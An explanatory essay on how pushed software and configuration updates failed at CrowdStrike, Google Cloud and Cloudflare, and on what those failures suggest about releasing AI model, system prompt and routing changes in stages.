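# Software updates pushed to everyone at once, and what their failures show about deploying AI

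## How one update reaches millions of machines or users

A software update is a change that a supplier makes to a program after people have begun to use it. Some updates wait for the computer's owner to decide whether and when to install them. Others, called pushed updates, are sent over the internet and take effect without the user choosing the moment. With pushed updates, a security company that learns of a new kind of attack in the morning can protect every customer by noon, including the many who would never have installed the update themselves. A faulty update can spread just as fast. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike pushed a faulty file to its customers and crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, according to Microsoft's estimate in *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024).

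Providers of AI models also push changes, and their users are even less involved. ChatGPT and Claude run on servers that their providers control, so once a provider changes a model, a user's next question goes to the changed version. Whether past faulty software updates hold lessons for these companies depends on how similar the two kinds of push are, and that depends first on what a supplier can change remotely.

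### Code, configuration, content and models

A single product can receive both pushed and user-chosen updates. CrowdStrike's Falcon uses a sensor, a program on each customer's computer that watches for signs of attack. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), new sensor code goes first to the company's own staff, then to early adopters, then to everyone else, and customers can choose for each part of their fleet whether to run the newest release or one of the two before it. But the sensor also reads files of detection patterns, which CrowdStrike calls Rapid Response Content. In July 2024, CrowdStrike sent those files from the cloud without giving customers that choice, so a company that had chosen to keep its code a release or two behind still got the new patterns when everyone else did.

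The patterns are a form of configuration. Google's *Configuration Design and Best Practices*, a chapter for people who run large services, divides a system into the software, the data it works on and the configuration, which is roughly the set of controls people use to adjust the system's behaviour. A configuration change alters the settings or data that running software reads, without changing the code. Such changes are attractive because they can take effect at once, whereas a code change usually goes through many small steps, with reviews and tests, and then needs a rebuild and a fresh installation. A single configuration change can also have wide effects. In Google's example, one bad firewall rule locks administrators out of their own system. Engineers often have no way to test configuration as they would test code. Cloudflare, whose network sits between many websites and their visitors,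 reports that a new setting reaches 90 per cent of its servers within seconds, and it considers that speed a feature.

A content update changes configuration data that the supplier replaces often, such as a security product's detection rules. CrowdStrike stresses that its Rapid Response Content is configuration data and neither code nor a kernel driver (a program that runs in the innermost part of the operating system). That is accurate, but the sensor's code acts on what it reads in the file, so a new file can make old code run in a way it never has before. Google's engineers also find it hard to separate code, configuration and data, because some systems take their configuration in a full programming language and some data sets contain stored procedures that amount to complex applications. For a customer, the label on the file matters less than which checks it passed before release and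 whether the customer could have delayed it.

AI adds a fourth thing to change. A language model's behaviour comes largely from its weights, the billions of numbers set by training, and a provider can swap one set of weights for another. It can also keep the weights and change what surrounds them: the system prompt (standing instructions placed before every conversation), the routing that decides which servers handle a request, or the software that turns the model's calculations into text. Any of these counts as a model update if it alters the answers. Small changes to the surroundings can matter. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic added an instruction to the system prompt of Claude Code, its programming tool, telling it to be brief. Together with other changes to the prompt, this made the tool worse at coding, according to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*.

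A changed default works like a pushed update for users who never open the settings, even though they could choose a different option. A month earlier Anthropic had lowered the default amount of reasoning in Claude Code from high to medium, because some users were waiting so long that the program seemed frozen. Anyone could set it back, and notices in the program pointed this out, yet most users stayed on medium until the company reversed the decision in April. Google's engineers warn that most people keep whatever the default is, so a wrong one does a lot of damage.

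### What happens to one message

A hosted model is one that runs on servers under the provider's control and that users reach over the internet. The path of a single message, simplified, and with details of Claude from Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), looks like this:

1. The application (a web page, a phone app, another company's program) assembles a request. It joins the new message to the earlier conversation, puts the system prompt in front and adds settings, such as how much the model should reason before it answers.
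2. A router picks a group of servers for the request. There may be separate groups for ordinary and for very long conversations, and more than one kind of chip. Anthropic uses three, from Amazon, Nvidia and Google.
3. The servers in that group already hold the weights. Anthropic's models are too large for one chip, so the company splits them across tens of chips or more.
4. The chips calculate a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Sampling software throws out the unlikely tail, typically keeping the tokens that together make up 99 or 99.9 per cent of the probability, and draws one of them at random.
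5. That token joins the text, and the calculation starts again for the next one, until the answer is complete.

The provider may run many copies of the model, but they are meant to be interchangeable, and no user owns one. A new system prompt is therefore added to the start of every conversation in that application. New weights produce the responses for everyone who uses that model, and a change to the sampling software affects every token it selects. Nothing changes on the user's own computer, so the user has nothing there to inspect or restore.

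"Every conversation" is an upper limit, though, and a change's actual reach depends on where in the path it is made. The Claude Code changes of spring 2026 affected that tool and two related products, but not customers who called Anthropic's models directly through its programming interface (API), because the faults lay in step 1. A routing fault affects only the requests that the router misdirects. Anthropic found that in August 2025 such a fault at first sent 0.8 per cent of the requests for one model, Sonnet 4, to the wrong servers. A routine change in how the company balanced its traffic then raised the figure to 16 per cent in the worst hour. The faults that degraded the answers were in the infrastructure and did not involve a new model.

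### Blast radius

Engineers have a word for how far a fault can spread. The blast radius of a change is the share of machines, users or services that one fault in it can harm before someone stops it. Cloudflare's engineers, for instance, write of building "blast radius protection" into the system that sends settings to their servers, so that a failure halts the process and serves as a warning before customers feel it. The term has no agreed unit of measurement. For comparing one release with another, a rough formula will do:

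harm ≈ population × share reached before someone stops the change × harm per unit

Suppose 12 million machines run a program, a faulty change causes ten hours of lost work on each machine it reaches, and the supplier notices and stops the change one hour after releasing it.

| How the change spreads | Share reached in one hour | Machines hit | Hours of work lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| To everyone within one minute | all | 12 million | 120 million |
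| Evenly over 24 hours | 1/24 | 500,000 | 5 million |

The fault, the engineers and their reaction time are the same in both rows. When a change spreads evenly, the share it reaches is the reaction time divided by the time the full rollout takes, up to a maximum of one. If the supplier cuts its reaction time to half an hour, the slow release causes 2.5 million fewer lost hours, but the fast one causes as many as before because it had already reached everyone after the first minute. If nobody notices the fault for two days, the slow release also reaches everyone and only delays some of the damage.

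Reaction times have varied widely. CrowdStrike withdrew its file after 78 minutes. The routing fault at Anthropic began on 5 August 2025, and the company deployed the fix on 4 September, 30 days later.

The formula covers a single faulty release, so the harm over a year also depends on how many faulty releases there are. An O'Reilly text on the reliability of Google's services lists the frequency of outages and the scope of the average outage as separate things to work on. Testing and design reviews make outages less frequent. Splitting customers or regions into compartments reduces the scope, and so the share in the formula, because a fault in one compartment can't spread to the next.

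Harm per unit is the weakest of the three terms because it averages over very unequal cases. A crashed laptop may spoil an afternoon, while a crashed check-in desk can hold up everyone in the queue. The machines that went down in July 2024 were less than one per cent of all Windows machines, and Microsoft attributed the wide economic effects to their use by enterprises that run critical services. Harm per unit also includes repair. Stopping a bad update does not by itself fix the machines it has already reached, and TechTarget's *CrowdStrike* (2024) reports that each affected machine needed manual repair. When all of them need a technician on the same day, each repair probably takes longer. The third term can therefore rise with the second, and the formula, which treats them as independent, will then understate the largest failures.

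### Millions of machines, a billion users

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI told developers that they could now offer their products to "our collective 1.2B weekly users" (*DevDay 2026 Recap*, 2026). Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said on stage that the same number of people use ChatGPT every week, according to Engadget's live coverage, *OpenAI Dev Day 2026* (2026). Earlier in the year, OpenAI had reported more than 900 million weekly users. It had also reported that its API, through which other companies' programs call its models, was processing over 15 billion tokens a minute.

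ChatGPT's 1.2 billion users are about 140 times as many as the 8.5 million computers hit in July 2024, but the two numbers measure different things. The 8.5 million are machines that a fault did hit, so that number already combines the first two terms of the formula. The 1.2 billion is a population, which is only the first term. Those people don't all open ChatGPT in the same hour, and they may not all get the same model when they do. The count of machines also leaves out the people who depend on them, such as the hundreds of patients one hospital computer may serve, and the count of ChatGPT users may leave out people who use OpenAI's models inside another company's product.

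A fault that reached only one per cent of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion users would affect 12 million people, more than the number of computers CrowdStrike's file affected. But the harm to each person might be smaller. A computer that won't start is useless until someone repairs it, whereas an odd answer from a chatbot may do no harm. It could still do considerable harm if the reader acts on it or if the model was writing code that other people will run.

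### The argument from precedent

The thought that AI providers should learn from software outages can be set out as an argument with five premises.

1. One push can reach everyone. A supplier with a single release can change what runs on all its customers' machines, or what all its users see, faster than anyone can react.
2. Testing misses some faults. However careful the checks before release, some defects show themselves only in use.
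3. Staging limits the harm. If a supplier releases a change to successively larger groups and checks for trouble before each step, a fault that testing missed will hurt a few users and not all of them.
4. Model updates are pushes of the same kind. What holds for code, configuration and content in the first three premises also holds for weights, system prompts and routing.
5. Dependence on a few providers makes the harm simultaneous. When hospitals, banks and software firms all build on the same handful of models, one bad update strikes them together, and they can't stand in for one another.

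The conclusion is that providers should release model updates as a careful supplier releases code, in stages and with a way to return to the previous version. Each premise is a factual claim, tested below against documented failures. The first two together imply that a faulty release will eventually get out and may reach everyone. The third provides the remedy, which requires more than a slow rollout because the arithmetic above works only if somebody notices the fault while the change is still spreading. Without the fourth, the record of software outages has no bearing on AI. The fifth concerns how much is at stake. If customers could switch to an unaffected provider within minutes, a bad model update would be an annoyance for each of them separately, and the case for treating it like the crash of July 2024 would be much weaker.

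## CrowdStrike's July 2024 update: content that skipped the checks on code

The crash of 19 July 2024 came from a counting error in code that had been running on customers' computers for almost five months. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis*, published on 6 August 2024, gives the fullest account. The episode is good evidence that a single push can reach everyone and that testing misses some faults. It is also evidence about which changes a company chooses to test, because CrowdStrike checked its code far more carefully than the files the code reads.

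### The missing 21st value

The code of CrowdStrike's Falcon sensor contains template types, which are sets of fields that a detection rule can test. An engineer makes a rule by filling in those fields with regular expressions, a compact notation for describing patterns in text. CrowdStrike sends the rules to customers in numbered channel files, and the sensor's Content Interpreter compares them with activity on the computer.

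On 28 February 2024 CrowdStrike released version 7.11 of the sensor, which added a template type for detecting attacks that abuse named pipes, a Windows mechanism that programs use to exchange data. The template type's definition listed 21 input fields, but the sensor code that collected the values for comparison supplied only 20.

For months this did no harm, because every rule had a wildcard in the 21st field. A wildcard matches anything, so the interpreter didn't need to look up the value. The automated tests consisted of 12 fixed cases with hand-picked data, all with a wildcard in that field. The stress test of 5 March was also unlikely to find the fault, because it tested the system under load with a rule meant to match every possible value. CrowdStrike released its first real rule of this type the same day and three more in April, and all four worked.

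On 19 July CrowdStrike released two more rules, one of which had an actual pattern in the 21st field. A program called the Content Validator had checked both rules beforehand against the definition, which listed 21 fields and so allowed a rule to use the 21st.

Once a sensor had received the new file, the next named-pipe event on the computer triggered the fault. The interpreter tried to fetch the 21st value from a list of 20, so it read memory beyond the end of the list, an error called an out-of-bounds read. The list held memory addresses, and in the crash that CrowdStrike analysed, the bytes after the 20th entry formed an invalid address. The code checked whether the address was zero, the usual sign of a missing value. It wasn't zero, so the code tried to read from it.

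When an ordinary application makes this mistake, Windows closes the application and keeps running. The Falcon driver runs in the kernel, where Windows cannot safely continue after such an error, so it halts the whole machine and shows a blue screen. Microsoft's *Windows Security best practices for integrating and managing security tools* (2024) explains why security companies accept this risk. A kernel driver can observe the entire system, can load before most malware does, and is hard to switch off, even for an attacker with administrator rights.

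Microsoft independently confirmed part of CrowdStrike's account of its own failure. It examined crash reports, found the same out-of-bounds read in the same driver, and confirmed that the driver had opened the channel file in question. Its engineers did not work out how the file's contents led to the bad read, so we have only CrowdStrike's word for the history of the tests and the validator. In TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*, Dustin Childs of Trend Micro, a competing security company, praised CrowdStrike's crisis response but doubted that its report was fully transparent. His example was CrowdStrike's habit of requiring outside researchers to sign non-disclosure agreements, so his doubt concerns the company's general conduct more than any particular gap in the report.

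### Why repair took days

The file was live from 04:09 to 05:27 UTC. It affected Windows machines with sensor version 7.11 or later that received it in those 78 minutes. It did not affect Mac or Linux machines, or Windows machines that came online later. Microsoft estimated that it affected 8.5 million computers, an average of about 109,000 a minute.

It was just after midnight on the east coast of the United States, when many office computers would have been off but servers and the machines in hospitals and airports tend to be running. The timing may therefore have spared many unimportant machines but not the most important ones. In Sydney it was early afternoon, and the first reports of trouble came from Australia, according to ITPro's *Shareholder lawsuit over 2024 CrowdStrike outage dismissed*.

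Withdrawing the file protected machines that hadn't yet received it but didn't help the others, because the sensor keeps its channel files on disk and the driver loads early in startup. A crashed computer restarted, loaded the driver, read the same file and crashed again, often before it could download a replacement. Microsoft's crash data fit this pattern. *Microsoft is Working with the Security Industry to Prevent Another CrowdStrike Outage*, on the technology site Thurrott, reports over 4 million crashes on over 2 million machines that day, or about two per machine, counting only customers who share crash reports with Microsoft.

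The supplier had reached all these computers over the internet, but nobody could repair them the same way, because remote repair tools need a computer that stays on. *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (Tully, Rao and colleagues, 2025) explains that someone needed direct access to each affected machine. The usual remedy was to start the computer in a restricted mode that leaves out most drivers and then delete the file. TechRadar's *Microsoft believes 8.5 million devices were affected by CrowdStrike update outage* describes this workaround as almost too simple, but a company with thousands of affected computers needed staff at every site to carry it out. BitLocker, the disk encryption built into Windows, could add another step, since a protected machine may require a long recovery key before it allows such a repair. Within days, TechTarget reported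 on a way around that obstacle.

Some administrators could automate the work, particularly for virtual machines in the cloud, because they can reach a virtual machine's disk from outside the machine. CrowdStrike helped Microsoft speed up repairs to machines on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. The insurer Parametrix found in *CrowdStrike's Impact on the Fortune 500* (2024) that industries relying on physical computers took longer to recover than those relying on the cloud. Microsoft first sent hundreds of engineers to work with customers, and Microsoft (2024) later reported that more than 5,000 support engineers were working around the clock.

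ITPro reports that about 97 per cent of the affected devices were probably working again by 24 July. CrowdStrike reported that by 29 July the number of Windows sensors online was about 99 per cent of what it had been before the update. That number normally varies by about one per cent from week to week. It includes sensors on machines that never crashed, so the share of crashed machines still out of service could have been well above one per cent.

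### The checks that content skipped

Content skipped the staged release that CrowdStrike used for its sensor code, and it did not go through the same internal tests and reviews as software updates, as TechTarget notes.

In its preliminary review, CrowdStrike gave three reasons for releasing the July rules without further tests: the template type had passed its stress test in March, the rules had passed the validator, and earlier rules of this type had worked. All three reasons shared a gap. The stress test and the earlier releases had never used the 21st field, and the validator was built on the assumption that the sensor would supply it. The four successful releases were therefore good evidence only that rules with a wildcard in that field were safe.

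The staged release of the code had gone well for the same reason. Version 7.11 was harmless with every rule that existed in February, so watching it for longer with those rules wouldn't have exposed the problem. Running an older version didn't help customers much, since it protected them only if it predated 7.11. The code became dangerous only when combined with a new rule, and the two first ran together on customers' machines at 04:09 on 19 July, when CrowdStrike sent the rule to all of them.

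CrowdStrike had a reason for treating content differently, because detection rules rolled out over weeks would be nearly useless against an attack already under way. That reason is strong in an emergency, but CrowdStrike describes the July file as part of regular operations, and its purpose was to gather data on techniques that attackers might be using. A delay of a few hours would probably have done customers little harm. CrowdStrike sent routine content by the same route as urgent content, so a routine update carried the risks of an emergency release.

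### Is content code?

There are good reasons for CrowdStrike's view that such content is configuration data and not code. The file held patterns and references to fields, and the processor never executed anything from it. The same file would have been harmless on a sensor that supplied 21 values, or on one that checked the length of its list before reading from it. The lasting repair was also a change to the sensor. On this view, the defect was in code that had gone through the full process without being caught.

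But the file determined what the code did. The channel file gave the interpreter a position in the list, and the interpreter, running in the kernel, used it to choose which memory to read. CrowdStrike advertises that new content lets the sensor detect new behaviour without a change to its code. If a supplier can change what kernel software does by sending a file, the reasons for testing kernel software also apply to the file.

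Certification shows how the label can mislead. CrowdStrike submits each new Windows sensor release to Microsoft's hardware certification programme, which runs a long series of tests on the sensor with the channel files current at the time. The certificate therefore covers the code in combination with that day's rules, but CrowdStrike can replace the rules without a new certificate. By July the rules had changed, so the tests behind the certificate no longer covered the combination customers were running.

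The disagreement depends on whether the interpreter can safely handle every file it might receive. If it can, a bad rule might still cause a missed attack or a false alarm but can't crash the machine, so lighter checks on content are easier to defend. CrowdStrike seems to have believed something like this, since it writes that it designed the interpreter to handle problematic content gracefully. But the interpreter lacked a length check, so some content could still crash it. Fuzz testing, in which engineers feed a program large numbers of random or malformed inputs, is an established way to look for such gaps. CrowdStrike first reported completing fuzz testing for this template type in its August report, after the crash.

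Content can cause harm even if the interpreter has no bugs. A rule that mistook an essential Windows program for malware and blocked it could disable a computer without any memory error. CrowdStrike itself lists surges of false detections and slow performance among the failures a new rule might cause. How much testing the file needed depended on what it could make the machine do, and the label "content" was a poor guide to that.

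### The six findings

The root cause analysis lists six findings, each with at least one fix. The last column below is a judgement about what each fix would have done if it had been in place before 19 July.

| Finding | Fix | Effect on the July crash |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. When CrowdStrike built the sensor, nothing compared the number of defined fields with the number supplied | The build tools make this comparison, in production since 27 July 2024 | Prevention, before the code shipped in February |
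| 2. The interpreter did not check that a requested value lay within its list | A length check, written on 25 July, and a correction that supplies all 21 values; release to older sensor versions due by 9 August | Prevention, even with the faulty file |
| 3. The tests used only wildcards in the 21st field | Tests with a real pattern in every field of every template type | Prevention, by crashing a test machine |
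| 4. The validator assessed rules on the basis of 21 inputs | A ban on anything but a wildcard in the 21st field; a general check due by 19 August | Prevention, by rejecting the file |
| 5. Only the first rule of a new template type went through tests on a running sensor | Tests for every new rule | Prevention, provided that the tests included named-pipe events |
| 6. New rules went to all customers at once | Release in stages, with checks and a waiting period between them, and more control for customers | Limited spread |

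Any one of the first five would probably have been enough to prevent the crashes, and all five were missing. But some of these fixes are tailored to this fault, so the case doesn't by itself show that prevention is the better investment. Comparing field counts catches only wrong counts, and nobody had thought to do it until a wrong count crashed 8.5 million computers. The tests for every field and every rule are broader, but they also depend on someone imagining the right conditions.

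Releasing content in stages would still have let some machines crash. If the first group had held one in a thousand of the machines that went down, about 8,500 computers would have failed. Those failures would have been hard to miss, because a sensor on a crashed machine stops reporting. Staged release also helps when nobody knows what the fault is. David Weston, the Microsoft vice president responsible for Windows security, told SecurityWeek that safe deployment practices were the best available tool for stopping outages, and that whether software runs inside or outside the kernel was a much smaller part of the problem.

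That may understate the kernel's role in this case. Outside the kernel, the same bad read would most likely have stopped the security program but left the computer running, so CrowdStrike could have sent a repair over the internet. There would have been just as many faulty releases, and they would have spread just as far, but they would have done far less harm to each machine. Microsoft has moved some of its own components out of the kernel, including the code that reads font files. CrowdStrike says that Windows still needs significant work before a robust security product can run without a kernel driver.

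### The damage, by kind of evidence

Microsoft published its figure of 8.5 million computers on 20 July, one day after the crash, without explaining how it got that number. The later crash reports are consistent with the figure but can't confirm it, since they come only from a sample of customers who agreed to send them.

Hospitals are the one sector for which researchers measured the disruption directly. Tully and colleagues had already built a system to watch for ransomware attacks on American hospitals. It repeatedly probed the internet addresses of hospitals that use Epic, a widely used health records system, and recorded which services replied. The researchers counted a hospital as disrupted if the number of replies differed from its average over the previous two weeks by at least two standard deviations, or if its public connection point for exchanging records stopped responding. Right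 after the update, 759 of 2,232 hospitals, or 34 per cent, were disrupted by this measure. Among the organisations that run the hospitals, failures of the record connections rose from an average of 6 a day in the preceding two weeks to 128 on 19 July.

The researchers then tried to work out what the 1,098 disrupted services were for. They classed 239 as patient-facing, including systems for viewing scans, fetal monitoring and patients' records. Another 169 supported operations, such as staff scheduling, and 58 supported research. The remaining services, well over half of the total, were irrelevant to patients or impossible to identify.

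Most of the outages were short. The study reports that 321 services (58.1 per cent) were restored within six hours and 43 (7.8 per cent) were down for more than 48 hours. The journal corrected these percentages in *Errors in Results* (2025). The figures probably count hospitals rather than services, because the percentages imply a total of about 553, which matches the number of hospitals that the address probes flagged, not the 1,098 services.

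These measurements come from outside the hospitals. A service that doesn't answer an outside probe may still work for the staff inside, and systems behind a firewall can fail undetected. The sample consists of Epic customers with public connection points, so it may not represent smaller hospitals. The link to CrowdStrike rests on timing, and Parametrix recorded a separate outage of Microsoft's Azure cloud in the central United States on 18 July, which could account for some of the failures. Tully and colleagues did not measure harm to patients. They note that losing clinical systems raises the risk of error, but that there is little data on how this affects patients' health.

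Delta cancelled about 7,000 flights in five days and disrupted the travel of more than a million customers, while United cancelled about 1,500 flights, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *DOT drops investigation of Delta for CrowdStrike outage* (2026). Both airlines had received the same faulty file, so much of the difference probably came from how their systems recovered. Delta had to reset 40,000 servers by hand. CrowdStrike and Microsoft blame Delta's outdated technology and its refusal of their help, according to CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta’s Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike*, though both companies have an interest in that explanation.

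The most quoted estimate of financial losses, $5.4 billion, comes from a model by Parametrix, which sells insurance against this kind of outage. Parametrix monitors the service status of about 6,000 technology companies and combined such data with its models of past failures. It estimated that the outage disrupted 124 of the 499 largest American companies by revenue (the Fortune 500 without Microsoft). The total covers direct losses, which the Society of Actuaries' *CrowdStrike Disruption* defines as lost revenue plus added expense. Health care accounts for $1.94 billion of it, banking for $1.15 billion and airlines for $0.86 billion. The total leaves out smaller companies, companies outside the United States and losses that spread from one business to the next, so the worldwide cost was probably higher.

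Individual figures within the total are less reliable. Parametrix's *CrowdStrike to Cost Fortune 500 $5.4 billion* (2024) gives an average loss of $143 million per airline. Delta puts its own loss at more than $500 million, which would be nearly 60 per cent of Parametrix's estimate for all six airlines together. The two figures can both be true, because Delta cancelled many more flights than the others. But Parametrix published its estimate on 24 July, before the data covered the full length of Delta's disruption, and Delta calculated its figure while preparing to sue.

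Insurers expected to bear only a small part of the losses. Parametrix put the insured share at 10 to 20 per cent, or $540 million to $1.08 billion, based on past studies rather than claims. CIO Dive reported that the risk-modelling company CyberCube estimated losses of $400 million to $1.5 billion for the whole cyber insurance market. Gorelick (2024) reported that the reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter also expected most of the damage to be uninsured. Some evidence from actual claims has since come out in court. United alleges that seven insurers paid their shares of its claim and that an eighth, Homesite, refused to pay $5 million, according to Insurance Business' *United Airlines says Homesite alone refused to pay its CrowdStrike claim* (2026).

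### The lawsuits

CrowdStrike is still paying for the episode. It reported to investors $18.1 million in related expenses, net of expected insurance payments, for the quarter that ended in April 2026. It has had considerable success in court, however. A federal judge dismissed the main shareholder suit in January 2026, finding no intent to deceive shareholders about the company's testing. A district court dismissed a suit by airline passengers in June 2025, and an appeals court upheld that decision in May 2026. One passenger has asked the US Supreme Court to hear the case (Curley, 2026, *Flyer Says Justices Must Hear CrowdStrike Tech-Outage Suit*). The dispute there concerns how far an airline deregulation law reaches and has little to do with software.

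Delta's suit bears most directly on how a supplier should release content. Delta sued in Georgia in October 2024, alleging breach of contract, computer trespass and gross negligence, among other things. The airline says that CrowdStrike released the update with hardly any testing and without staged deployment, and installed it on Delta's computers without its knowledge or consent. Before the suit, CrowdStrike's lawyer argued that the company's liability should be less than $10 million, according to Associated Press' *Delta and CrowdStrike clash over $500 million outage blame* (2024).

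The charge of gross negligence matters because of the gap between that sum and Delta's $500 million. Contracts commonly limit what a supplier owes for ordinary mistakes, but courts are often unwilling to apply those limits to gross negligence. *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (Reuters, 2025) reports that in May 2025 Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe allowed much of the case to proceed, including the attempt to prove gross negligence. CrowdStrike has also sued Delta. The two sides were still exchanging evidence, according to CrowdStrike's report for the quarter to April 2026, and in June 2026 The Atlanta Journal-Constitution described the question of blame as pending. The court has yet to decide whether sending untested content to every customer at once was grossly negligent or an ordinary mistake.

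## Cloud and network outages caused by one configuration change

Large cloud and network operators release new code to a few servers or regions at a time, much as CrowdStrike released its sensor. Many also run a separate system that copies settings and data to every server within seconds or minutes. New configuration can expose a defect everywhere at once, as in the CrowdStrike crash, even if the code was released gradually.

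Microsoft releases different kinds of changes at very different speeds on Azure Front Door, its worldwide network of servers that carries traffic between websites and their visitors. Tiwari, Srivastava and Chawla (2025), in *Azure Front Door*, write that new code takes two to three weeks to release. Shared security data, such as attack signatures, goes out daily in stages that include more than 12 hours of waiting. Until October 2025, a customer's changes to its own settings reached the whole world in 5 to 10 minutes, which Tiwari and colleagues describe as normal for the industry. Customers have good reason to want this speed, since a company that needs to steer visitors away from a broken server can't wait two weeks.

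### Google Cloud, 12 June 2025

Google's outage followed nearly the same course as the CrowdStrike crash. It began in Service Control, the core of the system that checks whether each request to a Google Cloud service is authorised and within the customer's quota. A copy of Service Control runs in each region and reads its rules from a database there, according to Google's incident report, which Ventrata, a customer, reposted in full as *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025). Google copied changes between those databases almost instantly because it manages quotas globally.

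On 29 May 2025 Google added code for further quota checks and released it region by region. The new code would run only after a particular kind of policy change, and none occurred during the rollout, so the lines that would later fail reached every region without being run.

At about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time on 12 June, a policy record with blank fields entered the databases and spread to every region within seconds. When Service Control read the blank fields, it tried to follow a null pointer, a reference that points to nothing. The code didn't handle that case, so the program crashed, restarted and crashed again.

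Google's engineers were at work within two minutes and knew the cause within ten. The new code came with a "red button", a switch for turning off the part of the program that handled those policies. The button was ready about 25 minutes into the outage and fully rolled out at about 40 minutes. Smaller regions recovered first. In some of the larger ones, so many copies of Service Control restarted together that they overloaded the database they all had to read, and full recovery took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes. Programs can avoid this overload if each copy waits a random time before trying again, and waits longer after every failure, but Service Control didn't do this. Some Google products took even longer to recover, which probably explains why Pingoru's *Multiple GCP products are experiencing Service issues* (2025) lists the incident as lasting 7 hours and 27 minutes.

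Google says that a feature flag would have caught the fault in staging. A feature flag is a switch that turns released code on or off without a new release, and Google uses such flags to enable a feature first for its own internal projects and then region by region. Whether a flag would have helped here depends on timing. If the blank record had arrived while only internal projects had the feature, the crash would probably have stayed small. But if Google had finished switching the feature on by 10 June, having encountered only well-formed policies, the blank record would still have crashed every region on 12 June. Similarly, CrowdStrike's four harmless rules did not show that the next one would be safe.

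Google has also promised to copy global data in increments, leaving time to detect problems, even where the business wants the data in every region to match almost immediately.

### Cloudflare, 18 November 2025

Cloudflare's outage began when the company changed database permissions to improve security and reliability. Cloudflare (2025) calls the outage its worst since 2019.

Cloudflare sells websites a bot detector, a machine-learning model that scores each request by how likely it is that an automated program sent it. The model takes its inputs, called features, from a file. A database query produced a new version of the file every five minutes, and Cloudflare sent each version to its entire network so that the detector could keep up with new kinds of bot. The file normally listed about 60 features. To run faster, the software that read it reserved memory in advance for at most 200.

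The query asked the database for the columns of a table with a certain name, without specifying which of two internal databases to look in. That had been harmless because the account running the query could see only one of them. At 11:05 UTC on 18 November, Cloudflare began to make the other visible too. The query now returned columns from both, and the file came out with more than 200 features. (Cloudflare doesn't explain the arithmetic. It writes that the rows "more than" doubled, but twice 60 is only 120.)

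The program that handles customers' traffic checked the file against its limit but had no sensible way to handle a failed check. The relevant line of code was written as if the check would always succeed. In Rust, the programming language Cloudflare uses for its newer software, a failure at a line written that way stops the program, so visitors to websites behind Cloudflare got an error page.

Cloudflare staff first suspected an attack, because the network kept recovering and then failing again, which is unusual for an internal error. The company's status page, which runs on outside servers so that it survives an outage, coincidentally went down at the same time, and some of the team suspected that someone was attacking both. There had also been a recent run of very large denial-of-service attacks, in which an attacker floods a network with traffic. The team first investigated trouble in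 Workers KV, a storage service, so they spent time redirecting traffic and limiting accounts.

Cloudflare's network repeatedly failed and recovered because the company was making the permission change gradually, one part of the database cluster at a time. Each run of the query produced a good or bad file depending on which part it used, and that file then went to the whole network. When a staged rollout of a faulty change is a third complete, it should leave a third of the servers broken and the rest healthy, so engineers can compare the two groups. Here, with a third of the cluster changed, all the servers would have been broken about a third of the time. Staging the permission change therefore made the fault harder to recognise.

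The first errors appeared at 11:28, according to Cloudflare's timeline, and an automated test detected them three minutes later. At 13:05 engineers reduced the damage by routing two services around the failing software. By 13:37 they were confident that the feature file was the trigger, and at 14:30 they replaced it worldwide with an older version. A backlog of login attempts then overwhelmed the customer dashboard for most of an hour, and the last services recovered at 17:06.

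### Failing open and failing closed

When a checking component breaks, the system around it can either let everything through unchecked (failing open) or block everything (failing closed). In November, Cloudflare was moving customers from an old version of its traffic software to a new one, and the same bad file reached both.

The new version failed closed: when it couldn't score how likely requests were to come from bots, it stopped serving them. The old version kept serving requests but gave each one a score of zero. For websites that didn't use the scores, it failed open, and visitors noticed nothing. But a score of zero marks a request as likely to come from a bot, so websites with rules for blocking bots turned away large numbers of real people. A default value that looks neutral to the programmer can still block real visitors, depending on how customers use it.

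For a bot detector, failing open seems the better choice, because a few hours of unwanted automated traffic usually harms a website less than a few hours offline. A login service should instead refuse access when it fails. Cloudflare Access, which controls who may enter companies' internal applications, also failed on 18 November, and Cloudflare says that nobody whose login failed reached the application behind it. Failing open would have let strangers in. Any check that fails open also carries a less obvious risk, because an attacker who learns how to break it can get past it.

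Google's Service Control is part of a system that checks both quotas and authorisation. Google plans to split the program into isolated modules and have it keep serving requests when a check fails. That seems safe for quotas, where some customers would use more than their allowance for an hour. Letting requests through when an authorisation check fails would expose customers' data, and it is unclear from Google's report how far the plan extends to those checks.

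A third option, often available, is to keep using the last configuration that worked. During a Microsoft outage in September 2026, some gateways that connect companies' own networks to Azure restarted and couldn't fetch their configuration from an overloaded central service, according to Microsoft's *Azure status history* (2026). After about 30 minutes of failed attempts, they loaded a locally stored copy and reconnected, more than three hours before Microsoft had fully repaired the central service. An old configuration may lack the latest attack signature or a customer's latest change, but for a few hours that is usually a small loss.

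After the November outage, Cloudflare decided that its critical systems should log a faulty configuration file and then either fall back to a known good state or pass traffic without a score. It had not finished this work when the next outage came, 17 days later.

### Four more outages

That outage, on 5 December 2025, began with an urgent security fix. Researchers had just disclosed a serious vulnerability in React, a widely used toolkit for building websites, and Cloudflare wanted its firewall to inspect more of each request. It enlarged the memory buffer for this from 128 kilobytes to 1 megabyte and released the change gradually. An internal testing tool didn't support the larger buffer. Because the tool had no effect on customers' traffic, engineers switched it off, using the company's global configuration system, which can't release changes gradually. The older traffic software skipped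 the disabled rule as intended, then tried to read the results the rule would have produced, and failed because there were none. Cloudflare (2025) writes that this defect had been in the code for many years. The affected customers accounted for about 28 per cent of Cloudflare's web traffic.

The urgent change was staged and did no harm, but a minor cleanup change made alongside it reached every server within a minute. Cloudflare's new software failed in the November outage and its old software failed in the December one, while the other version kept working each time. Cloudflare correctly notes that a language with a strong type system, such as Rust, prevents the December error, but the program that stopped in November was written in Rust.

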